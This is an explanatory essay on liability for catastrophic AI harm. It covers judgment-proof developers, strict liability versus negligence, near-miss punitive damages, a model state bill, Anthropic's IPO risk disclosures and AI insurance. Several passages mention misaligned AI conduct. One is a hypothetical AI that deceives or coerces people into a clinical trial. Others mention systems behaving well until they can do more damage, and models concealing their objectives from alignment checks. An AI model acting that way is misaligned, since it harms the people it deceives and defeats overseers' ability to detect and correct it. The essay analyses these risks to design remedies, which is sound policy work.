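# Corporate responsibility for AI risks that a company's money cannot repair

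## Harms larger than a company can pay for

Corporate responsibility for AI risks concerns what a company that builds artificial intelligence owes the people its systems might harm. Usually, the company pays for the harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright dispute, and Semafor reported that some of the money was coming from the company's own funds.

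Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, warn that their products could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control. Such a disaster might cost more than any developer owns, and money could not repair some of the losses.

The ordinary rule that whoever causes harm pays for it fails when the harm is larger than a company can pay for. Lawyers, economists and AI developers disagree about how to respond. Some want courts to make developers pay more, and some want a larger pool of money available to cover the harm. Others would rather prevent the harm through legislation, or limit liability so that useful work can continue. Still other proposals would have the companies' owners give away their AI wealth or share control with people who have no money at stake.

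### How liability is meant to work

Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them. If the victim wins, the court orders the defendant to pay compensatory damages, money to make up for harm such as hospital bills, lost wages or a burnt warehouse. If the defendant behaved outrageously, the court may add punitive damages to punish the defendant or deter others.

Economists care at least as much about whether companies take precautions before an accident. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent accidents that cost $3 million on average. A company that never pays for accidents saves $1 million by skipping the precaution, but one that does pay would lose $3 million to save $1 million, so it buys the precaution. Officials don't have to work out which precautions are worthwhile, because the company does this itself and knows its own business better than any outsider.

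Courts apply two main liability rules. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. If a criminal used an AI model to write destructive software, and the developer had done all the testing and filtering a court could reasonably expect, the developer would have to pay only under strict liability, and only for the damage it was held to have caused.

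Limited liability and insolvency law also restrict what victims can collect. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so victims have a claim on the company but not on its owners' houses and savings. A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts. A bankruptcy court then divides what is left among the creditors, and accident victims are normally paid after any lender who took collateral. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award.

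Compensation can fail in four ways, which call for different remedies. The harm may exceed the company's assets. Money may be unable to restore what was lost. The harm may be too diffuse to trace to the company. Or there may be no court left to order payment and nobody left to pay.

### When the harm exceeds the assets

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis of defendants whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage has no reason to treat a $100,000 judgment as worse than a $30,000 one, since either takes everything. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, concluded that such people engage in too much risky activity. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the most it can lose is the $100 million.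 He also concluded that they take too little care when they engage in the activity.

The model behind this is short. Let *x* be the cost of the care a company takes, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. The best level of care for everyone together is the one that minimises

*x + p(x)L*

which is the cost of precautions plus the average cost of accidents. Now give the company assets *y*, smaller than *L*, and put it under strict liability. It can never pay more than *y*. If it is indifferent to risk as such, it minimises

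*x + p(x)y*

and stops spending on care too early.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has $130 billion, and its new model has a 2 percent chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. Extra testing would cost $2 billion and cut the chance to 1 percent. This is a bargain for society because it removes $50 billion of expected harm. But the developer can pay at most $130 billion, so its own expected payment falls only from $2.6 billion to $1.3 billion. A developer that considers only its own finances would skip the testing, because it costs $2 billion and saves the company $1.3 billion.

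Under a negligence rule, the same developer would test if courts treated testing as part of reasonable care, because spending $2 billion on it would avoid an expected liability of $2.6 billion. Shavell proved more generally that negligence produces proper care at some levels of wealth where strict liability does not. But a careful developer owes its victims nothing under negligence, so it has no financial reason to ask whether the model was worth building.

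Being judgment-proof is a matter of degree. The developer in the example would pay up to $1.3 billion for that one-point reduction in risk, or up to $2.6 billion if it had twice the assets. It would need the full $5 trillion in assets to be willing to pay the $50 billion that the reduction is worth to everyone else.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes, however, following the economist T. Randolph Beard, that a company facing ruin gets a slight discount on precautions, because victims could otherwise have seized the money it spends on them. This effect is weakest for rare catastrophes. In the example, the discount is 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million, which is far too little to change the decision.

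Shavell's two results concern what the company does. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) applies the analysis to AI and also covers the victims. It describes both "underdeterrence", where the company takes too little care because its liability stops at its ability to pay, and "undercompensation", where the victims absorb the rest of the loss.

### When more money would not help

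A richer defendant would fix both of those failures but could not bring anyone back to life. Damages for a death go to the survivors, not to the person who lost the most.

Governments put a price on deaths when they decide, for example, whether a safer road junction is worth building. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the cost that individuals are willing to bear to reduce risks that could lead to death, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021). The department noted in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* that people make such trades when they choose jobs and products. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The department currently uses that value for analyses with a base year of 2025.

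The $14.2 million figure is based on how people trade money against small risks of death, so it doesn't imply that anyone would accept that sum to be killed. It is therefore useful for deterrence, where a company has to weigh a small probability of killing people against the cost of a precaution, but much less useful as compensation. A solvent company that had to pay $14.2 million for every death it caused might be very careful, even though the payments would not bring anyone back.

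Diffuse harm is a separate problem from insolvency because it can shield a company from liability no matter how much money the company has. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes the insolvent injurer from the "disappearing defendant", whom the victims never catch, and notes that earlier writers had used the two terms as synonyms. If a developer expects victims to trace only one in ten of its harms back to it, it can expect to pay for only a tenth of them.

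AI could cause many harms of this kind. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, describes a register of 103 AI risks, compiled with the charity Oxfam. It includes the case of a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying too heavily on an algorithm. If that happens across a whole profession, patients everywhere get slightly worse care. Hardly any could prove that this caused their bad outcome, let alone identify the company responsible.

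The last way liability fails makes AI unusual among industrial risks. A lawsuit needs a functioning court, a defendant and a living plaintiff, so liability adds nothing to a company's caution about an event that would kill everyone. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the probability of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Nobody can check these personal judgments, but if the probability is anywhere near those levels, it is too high to ignore. Zvi Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to investors in his newsletter *thezvi*, writing that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. A company's managers would still want to avoid their own deaths, but that doesn't necessarily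 give them a reason to weigh everyone else's lives.

### What Anthropic could pay

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in late 2026, so its case allows a comparison with real figures. On June 30, 2026, the company held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the filing as Mowshowitz quotes it. Together these come to $131.7 billion. The share sale then raised $81.3 billion and a private placement raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* The total is roughly $239 billion, not counting what the company earned and spent between June and the sale, or the costs of the sale.

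The other side of the comparison has four harms. Friedman gives two real ones, neither related to AI: about $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and about $16 trillion as the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The $5 trillion cyberattack is hypothetical. The figure for one million deaths is based on the official value of $14.2 million per death.

| Harm | Cost | Share covered by the June money ($131.7 billion) | Share covered with the share sale added ($239 billion) |
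|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | all | all |
| Hypothetical cyberattack | $5 trillion | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| One million deaths | $14.2 trillion | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Coronavirus pandemic, US cost | $16 trillion | 0.8% | 1.5% |

Anthropic could have paid for the damage from Hurricane Katrina out of its June balance of $239 billion and had almost $7 billion left. Whether the company is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court awards, therefore depends on the harm. At the official value of a life, that balance would cover about 16,800 deaths, and if a million people died it would come to $239,000 per death.

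A court would not necessarily award $14.2 million for a death, and awards vary a good deal with the victim's age and earnings. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure, because even at a tenth of the official value, a million deaths would cost $1.42 trillion, about six times the money.

Trout reached a more relaxed view of the industry by considering a smaller harm of about $20 billion, the most that Trout estimated commercial insurance would cover for a single firm. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though that company did not fund the research. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a bill of that size, since each had net assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions. Several start-ups probably could not. Anthropic was a doubtful case in 2025, when it was valued at around $60 billion, but Trout thought it might survive by raising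 more capital if investors were not scared off.

Anthropic's June balance was more than six times $20 billion, which removes the earlier doubt about the company. But the $20 billion test was based on the limits of the insurance market, which are a poor guide to how bad an accident could be. Even assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars would cover only a fraction of a $5 trillion or $14 trillion loss, so the largest technology companies are judgment-proof too.

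### Why market value is not money for victims

The table should use Anthropic's cash rather than its market value, which passed $1 trillion when the company listed. Using market value would raise the share covered in the cyberattack from about 5 percent to 20 percent or more.

A share price is what buyers will pay for a claim on a company's future profits after it has met its debts, including court judgments. If a company worth $1 trillion is ordered to pay $1 trillion in damages, its shares become roughly worthless. It cannot raise the money by issuing more shares, because the buyers would know that their money would go to the victims. At most, the victims could take over the business in bankruptcy and wait for its profits.

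Those profits would have shrunk. Anthropic warned in its filing that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An incident at Anthropic itself would presumably hurt the company more. Trout points out that most of what AI start-ups own is intangible, such as algorithms and reputation, and that such assets often fetch little when a company defaults. The most valuable asset left to sell might be the model that caused the disaster. Much of the company's remaining value is the knowledge of its employees, who are free to leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete clauses.

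An AI company's suppliers also have claims on its cash. Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements that run for seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. Its arrangements with SpaceX alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Customers pay largely by use, but many infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could therefore strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default. After a catastrophe, customers might leave within weeks, but Anthropic would still owe its computing suppliers, who would be creditors alongside the victims.

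Some wealth has also moved, or can move, out of the company's reach. NPR puts the stake of each of Anthropic's seven founders at more than $20 billion and the employees' combined equity at an estimated $232 billion. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. The proceeds belong to them, and limited liability ordinarily prevents anyone who later wins a judgment against Anthropic from collecting that money.

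### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic described much of this problem in the prospectus it published on October 26, 2026. A prospectus sets out a company's finances and risks before its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic's lists risks on 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing.

Companies normally list many risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from investors who later complain that nobody warned them, and the lists don't give probabilities. Anthropic's list is still unusual in its contents. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people hold this concern even "within our organization". The company also described AI systems that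 might take harmful actions at scale with no human involved, and criminals who might use its models for cyberattacks or in biology. It conceded that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intend, may decline as the models get better at concealing their objectives.

Anthropic was less definite about lawsuits. It expects that customers and users could bring claims over the actions of AI agents, programs that work on their own for long periods with access to a customer's systems. The legal framework for such claims is uncertain, according to a draft of the prospectus that Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) described in September. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the summary of risks in the published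 version: "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient".

The passage on insurance in Anthropic's IPO filing goes furthest. Anthropic warned that individual insurers, and even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (full sentence in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It added that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms or at all, leaving it with "potentially significant uninsured losses" (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). This comes close to admitting a strictly uninsurable risk, in which the harm is so large that victims could not collect an award for it from the company or its insurers.

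Anthropic's filing treats the uninsured loss as the company's own. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the prospectus covers what shareholders could lose because of AI but omits what everyone else could lose because of Anthropic's products. Shavell's analysis strengthens this objection. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so in a $5 trillion disaster, nearly all of the uninsured loss would fall on people who never bought a share.

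Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document for those people, a "Public Risk Statement". This could build on an existing legal requirement. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Delaware, where it is incorporated, requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. But Anthropic also listed candour among its risks, telling investors that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation".

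## The case for making developers pay

Supporters of heavier liability think AI developers pay too little even for harms they can afford. They also see a way to charge developers in advance for harms, such as a pandemic, that heavier liability could not make them rich enough to pay for afterward. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has made the fullest case for this approach. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, published a similar model bill in July 2026.

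### Private gains and other people's risks

Developers and their customers receive most of the benefits of more capable AI, but people who had no say bear most of the risk, according to Weil's *The limits of liability* (2024). Economists call this a negative externality. A customer who thinks a model is dangerous can refuse to buy it, but a stranger who dies because someone used it to attack a power grid had no such choice. The model's price doesn't reflect the danger to him.

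In Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil described a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The bet is worth about $50 billion to the company. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, a loss to everyone else of about $114 billion at the official US value of $14.2 million per life. A company that had to pay for those expected deaths would turn the bet down.

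Governments could tax the danger instead, as many do with carbon dioxide. Weil used to campaign for carbon taxes but thinks AI needs a different tool. A tax suits carbon dioxide because every tonne does the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. The danger of an AI system depends on how carefully the developer built it, so a tax on large models would charge careful and careless companies alike. Victims of AI can also often identify the system that hurt them.

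Liability also pushes companies to go beyond known safety practices, as Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of, or to delay a release until better ones exist.

### Dynamite, tigers and software

American law already applies strict liability to some dangerous activities. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for injuries from flying rubble, and someone who keeps a pet tiger must pay when it bites a neighbour, even if they took reasonable precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that the law should treat frontier AI the same way.

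Lawyers usually call an activity abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. This test comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Weil argues that training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power. Whether the risk stays high despite reasonable care is more open to dispute.

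He thinks the negligence standard is too narrow. If a driver in a large SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. Similarly, a developer that runs all the standard tests would probably escape liability if a criminal then tricked the model into running a huge scam, even if the developer's engineers knew that the safeguards were weak. Product liability has much the same limit, since a plaintiff who objects to a product's design must usually show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury. If nobody knows how to make an AI system safe, there may be no such alternative.

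Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, disagrees about what negligence covers. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2014 Pennsylvania case in which the court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, a jury could find that a developer was negligent to release a model at all. This weakens Weil's claim that negligence does not cover such decisions. Still, a plaintiff would have to persuade the jury that the release was unreasonable, which would be expensive against a company that knows far more about the model.

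The comparison with dynamite has its own problems. Courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to people who sell dangerous goods, such as guns, as opposed to people who use them. And as more companies learn to build powerful models, the activity will look more common. Ramakrishnan also points out that AI models bring large benefits to people who pay nothing for them. A developer that must pay for every misuse may refuse to supply a piece of code that nearly everyone would use well. Weil would subsidise the public benefits separately, but a general subsidy would not make the developer more willing to supply that code.

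Weil himself thinks that courts are unlikely to adopt his view without help. Legislatures could simply declare the activity abnormally dangerous.

### The Future of Life Institute's bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a draft law for state legislatures to adopt, would make developers pay for catastrophic harm. The main reason for doing so is that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when only the developer knows how it designed, trained and tested the model, according to the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026).

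The bill covers companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that control a frontier model. It defines a frontier model as one that can work in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning, and could cause harm on the scale the bill addresses. The 10²⁶ figure is in square brackets, so states can change it. This threshold applies to the company rather than to the model that did the damage, so a frontier developer would also be liable for a smaller model with dangerous abilities. The bill does not count passive investors as developers. It also excludes businesses that only use, host or resell a model, although those businesses remain liable under other laws.

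Liability begins when a model causes any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from a single event or add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models. A hundred unconnected deaths in a year would therefore count as much as one explosion that killed a hundred people.

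A developer could not defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, that the model had no defect, or that the model acted on its own in a way nobody expected. Contracts could not force victims into arbitration or make the developer's customers pay the damages it owes. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect full damages from any one of them, and that company could then recover the others' shares.

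A developer could still argue that the harm fell below the thresholds, that its model did not cause the harm, or that its contribution was too remote. Victims would have six years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run or modify it, would be liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. The bill has no provision on criminals who misuse a model that the developer kept private. The Institute clearly wants to cover such misuse, since its main example is a model that helps someone make a bioweapon, but a developer could still argue that the criminal, not the model, caused the deaths.

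For smaller harms, the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) outlines a companion bill. The bill would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, so that victims could use states' existing product liability rules.

The catastrophe thresholds are low compared with what a large developer owns. A hundred deaths would cost $1.42 billion at the official value, and the $131.7 billion that Anthropic held in June 2026 would cover about 9,300. Between 100 and 9,300 deaths, liability would give such a company a real reason to take more care. Beyond that, the company would have no more money to lose. Letting victims collect from several developers helps only a little. Weil estimates in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that it raises the largest harm victims could collect for by less than a factor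 of ten.

### Charging for near misses

Weil would make companies pay for the risk of the larger harms before those harms occur. After a near miss, an incident that caused small, compensable harm but could have gone much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the company had risked.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough willing participants, so it deceives or coerces people into joining. Some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably believed the system was safe when releasing it. Luckily, the system misbehaved in a way that people noticed, because a more patient one might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

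Suppose 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, and releasing the system had carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost was $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Plaintiffs will not always have such similar injuries, so Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a general formula for one plaintiff's share:

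*S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*

| Term | Meaning | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Expected uninsurable harm that the defendant risked | 1/100,000 × $50 trillion = $500 million |
| *CP* | This plaintiff's compensatory damages | $2 million |
| *CT* | Total expected compensable harm to all plaintiffs | $20 million |
| *EP* | Elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury | 1.5 times *EA* |
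| *EA* | Average of that elasticity over all the compensable harm | – |
| *S* | This plaintiff's punitive damages | $500 million × 0.1 × 1.5 = $75 million |

Elasticity here measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2. In the clinical trial, the elasticity would be high for an injury caused by the system's deception, because fixing the deception would probably also make a catastrophe less likely. It would be low for a wrong dose caused by a typing error.

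The shares add up to *N* if *EA* is an average weighted by each plaintiff's part of the harm, and if the total harm turns out as expected. Adding up *S* over all plaintiffs gives

*(N/EA) × sum of (CP/CT) × EP*

The sum then equals the weighted average *EA*, which cancels and leaves *N*. In the worked example, the first plaintiff gets $75 million and the others share the remaining $425 million.

This construction changes what a developer gains from different precautions. Suppose the developer halves the expected harm to ordinary plaintiffs without changing the catastrophic risk. It saves $10 million in compensation but still owes $500 million in punitive damages. If it halves the catastrophic risk instead, it saves $250 million in punitive damages.

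### What the Constitution allows

In the worked example, the punitive damages are 37.5 times the plaintiff's compensation. The leading case on such ratios is the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). A Utah jury had awarded $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer that mishandled a claim, and the state's courts set the compensation at $1 million. The Court struck down the punitive award. It set no strict limit, but held that few awards with ratios much beyond single digits will satisfy constitutional due process. It said that four to one might be close to the constitutional limit, and that one to one may be the most a court can award when the compensation is already substantial.

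Two million dollars is substantial compensation. If punitive damages were limited to nine times compensation, the plaintiff would get $18 million in punitive damages instead of $75 million. A one-to-one limit would reduce that to $2 million and, across all the plaintiffs, would allow only $20 million of the $500 million. Either limit would cut a larger share of the damages in Weil's clinical trial, where the ratio is 200 to 1.

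The Court accepted, however, that higher ratios may be proper when an outrageous act causes only a small economic loss, or when an injury is hard to detect. It has also compared punitive damages with the harm that might have happened. In a 1993 case, it upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, but the ratio fell to ten to one once the Court counted what the plaintiffs would have lost if the defendant's scheme had worked.

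The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) mostly keeps that from applying to near misses. The Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that the potential harm in its earlier cases meant harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of *N* is harm to other people. A plaintiff may use the danger to the public to show how badly the company behaved, but the jury may not increase the damages to punish the company for that danger.

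State law is another barrier, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. Weil calls removing that requirement a big request and does not expect courts to grant it. A state legislature could remove it, and Weil thinks a clear statute might also ease the constitutional problem by giving companies fair notice of what they could owe. Large state civil penalties for near misses might help too, since the Court compares punitive awards with such penalties. But no state can override the Court's reading of due process, and under current case law Weil's scheme would probably collect only a small part of *N*.

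### Putting a price on a disaster that did not happen

Even without that limit, juries would have to estimate *N*. In the worked example, an expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would arrive at $5 billion, and one who put it at 1 in a million would arrive at $50 million.

Weil suggests starting with particular ways a system could cause disaster, such as by helping terrorists make a pathogen. For each one, evaluators would estimate the chance that the system is able to do it, then the chance that it would if it could. If the first chance is 10 percent and the second is 1 in 10,000, the combined chance is the 1 in 100,000 given above. Evaluators would then multiply each combined chance by the harm that would result and add up the products. The total is a minimum for *N*, because nobody can list every way a system could cause disaster.

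He gives three answers to the objection that this is guesswork. Juries already put figures on pain and suffering after hearing rival experts. Their errors matter less if the awards are too high as often as they are too low, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. Regulators also need to estimate the danger, usually before anything has gone wrong.

The last reply is only partly convincing. A regulator can decide that a test is worth requiring without settling whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, but a jury has to choose a number. Hindsight is also a problem for Weil's argument. He argues that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen the system fail, but also that *N* must reflect what a reasonable developer would have estimated before the failure. He reconciles these claims by arguing that a failure can reveal what the developer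 should have known. That is true, but it is hard for jurors to learn from the accident without concluding that it was always likely.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed an earlier scheme that leaves less to discretion. Punitive damages would rise by a fixed formula based on how many items the incident matched on a checklist of dangerous features. Weil finds the checklist arbitrary because some features are matters of degree and the formula counts all features equally. He would accept a simpler formula than his own if someone found one that tracked the real risk.

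### Catastrophes without a warning

A punitive award of $500 million reflects the full risk only if the near miss was almost certain to happen. If it had only a 1 percent chance of happening, a developer would treat the award as an expected cost of $5 million. The court would have to award $50 billion to make the developer take the whole risk into account. Weil's formula does this if *CT* is the harm that the developer should have expected in advance, because *CT* then falls to $200,000. But he also suggests that courts could use the harm that the system actually did, which would leave the developer paying far too little.

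If the chance of a near miss were only 0.01 percent, there would be ten near misses for every catastrophe. The necessary award would then be $5 trillion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. Weil warns more generally that punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but probably can't deter the worst harms if there are only ten. A company with Anthropic's June balance could pay the necessary award for the $50 trillion loss only if there were at least about 380 near misses per catastrophe.

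Nobody knows the real ratio. Weil told Filan that he did not know how the probabilities of different harms were distributed, or whether some kinds of failure come with no near misses. He expects problems with some systems to show early, either because the system has a narrow goal, such as finishing the trial, or because it tries something ambitious and fails. Filan worried about systems capable enough to get away with it. The most dangerous systems might be the least likely to give a warning, in which case Weil's method would work worst for them. Weil accepts that other policies, such as government approval before release, would then be necessary.

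If a statute made the rule clear beforehand, expecting to pay could be enough to change what developers do, even if no near miss ever happened. Courts can't give such notice, because they announce rules only when they decide cases, and a catastrophe might come before the first case.

### Hiding the smoke instead of putting out the fire

A developer that fears near-miss damages could also try to prevent only the near misses. It might train a model never to deceive people in clinical trials without reducing its general tendency to deceive. Weil told Filan he was worried about this.

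He guards against this with the elasticity term, which gives the largest awards for injuries whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely. The formula also spreads *N* over whatever compensable harm is left, so a company gains little by preventing half of the visible incidents but a great deal by preventing all of them. In the worked example, a developer that eliminated every compensable injury would save $520 million, more than twice what it would save by halving the catastrophic risk. If eliminating the injuries also costs less, the rule wrongly favors that over reducing the catastrophic risk. The elasticity term can't correct this, because it takes effect only once somebody has an injury to sue over.

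Suppressing every incident may be hard, particularly for a model with millions of users. Training that removes many kinds of visible misbehaviour may well reduce hidden misbehaviour too, and Weil's scheme depends on that connection. Ramakrishnan has a related worry that liability discourages companies from investigating their own risks.

### When negligence works better than strict liability

Ramakrishnan's most serious objection to strict liability builds on Shavell's finding that a negligence rule can lead a company to take more care than strict liability does when the company could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer with $900 billion in assets can release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it would lose everything in either disaster.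 Its expected loss is therefore $9 billion both times, and it has no financial reason to give up the extra profit, even though the second release adds $40 billion in total expected harm.

Under negligence, the safer release might save the company, because a jury could find that it had taken reasonable care and let it keep its assets. If the safer release raised the chance of that verdict by 20 percentage points, the increase would be worth $1.8 billion to the company in advance. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers would have more influence over the release under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, they can tell executives that better testing might save the company. Under strict liability, they can't say that about a catastrophe the company could never pay for.

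How far this goes depends on the numbers. Ramakrishnan also describes a developer that has $5 billion in assets, might cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table below follow from those figures.

| Programme | Cost | Risk of disaster | Company's total expected cost under strict liability | Society's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
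| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic programme, at an expected cost of $60 million. Negligence does better if courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the company would then pay $50 million for that programme and owe nothing after an accident. But if courts demanded the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the company would choose the basic one again. Negligence therefore gives this company a strong enough incentive only for the advanced programme, although Ramakrishnan writes that it gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the better ones. The company would need more than $30 billion before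 it chose the comprehensive programme to escape liability, and above $37.5 billion it would choose that programme under strict liability too.

Victims can also receive less money under a negligence rule. After a $1 trillion disaster, strict liability would give them the developer's $900 billion, but under negligence they would get nothing if a jury found that the developer had been careful.

Weil's scheme can address Ramakrishnan's example without any inquiry into whether the developer was careful. *N* is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one, so near-miss damages would make the developer count the $40 billion difference that is otherwise missing from its decision. It would also have to count the first $10 billion, which a careful developer could ignore under negligence. With $900 billion in assets, it could pay the full award for the riskier release as long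 as near misses were at least about six times as likely as the catastrophe. Weil would also require insurance for companies that could not pay or did not take the risk seriously.

The Institute's bill contains no near-miss damages. It would apply strict liability to the largest disasters, where Ramakrishnan's objection is strongest, and leave the developer in his example with no financial reason to choose the safer release.

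## The case for insurance and shared funds

Under strict liability and near-miss damages, a developer can pay only what it owns. Supporters of insurance want to add money from insurers, investors, rival developers and, in the end, taxpayers. They also expect this to make developers safer, because anyone who would have to pay for a developer's disaster has a reason to inspect the developer first and refuse cover until it fixes any problems found.

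### What insurers cover now

Many businesses already have some insurance against AI accidents, because their cyber and general liability policies don't mention AI and so don't exclude it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies in March 2026. The insurers had not priced this risk, and many probably did not know how much of it they had taken on.

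Insurers are now withdrawing that cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, produced clauses that have let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such filings. A business can instead buy a specialist AI policy, but the largest of these pay at most $50 million, which is equal to the official value of three and a half lives.

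Developers have little insurance against a catastrophe. Trout is almost certain that their existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The policies also limit what the insurer pays for any one error. After talking to insurers, Trout thought that a few might cover specific AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered. The market would probably fail for coverage much above $500 million. The 100 deaths that would trigger the Future of Life Institute's bill amount to almost three times that figure at the official value of a life.

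Insurance works best when an insurer has many customers whose accidents are unrelated, so that everyone's premiums can pay for the few who have one. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so a defect in one model could produce thousands of claims at once. Past claims are also a poor guide to future ones, since the length of the tasks AI agents can finish alone doubles roughly every four months.

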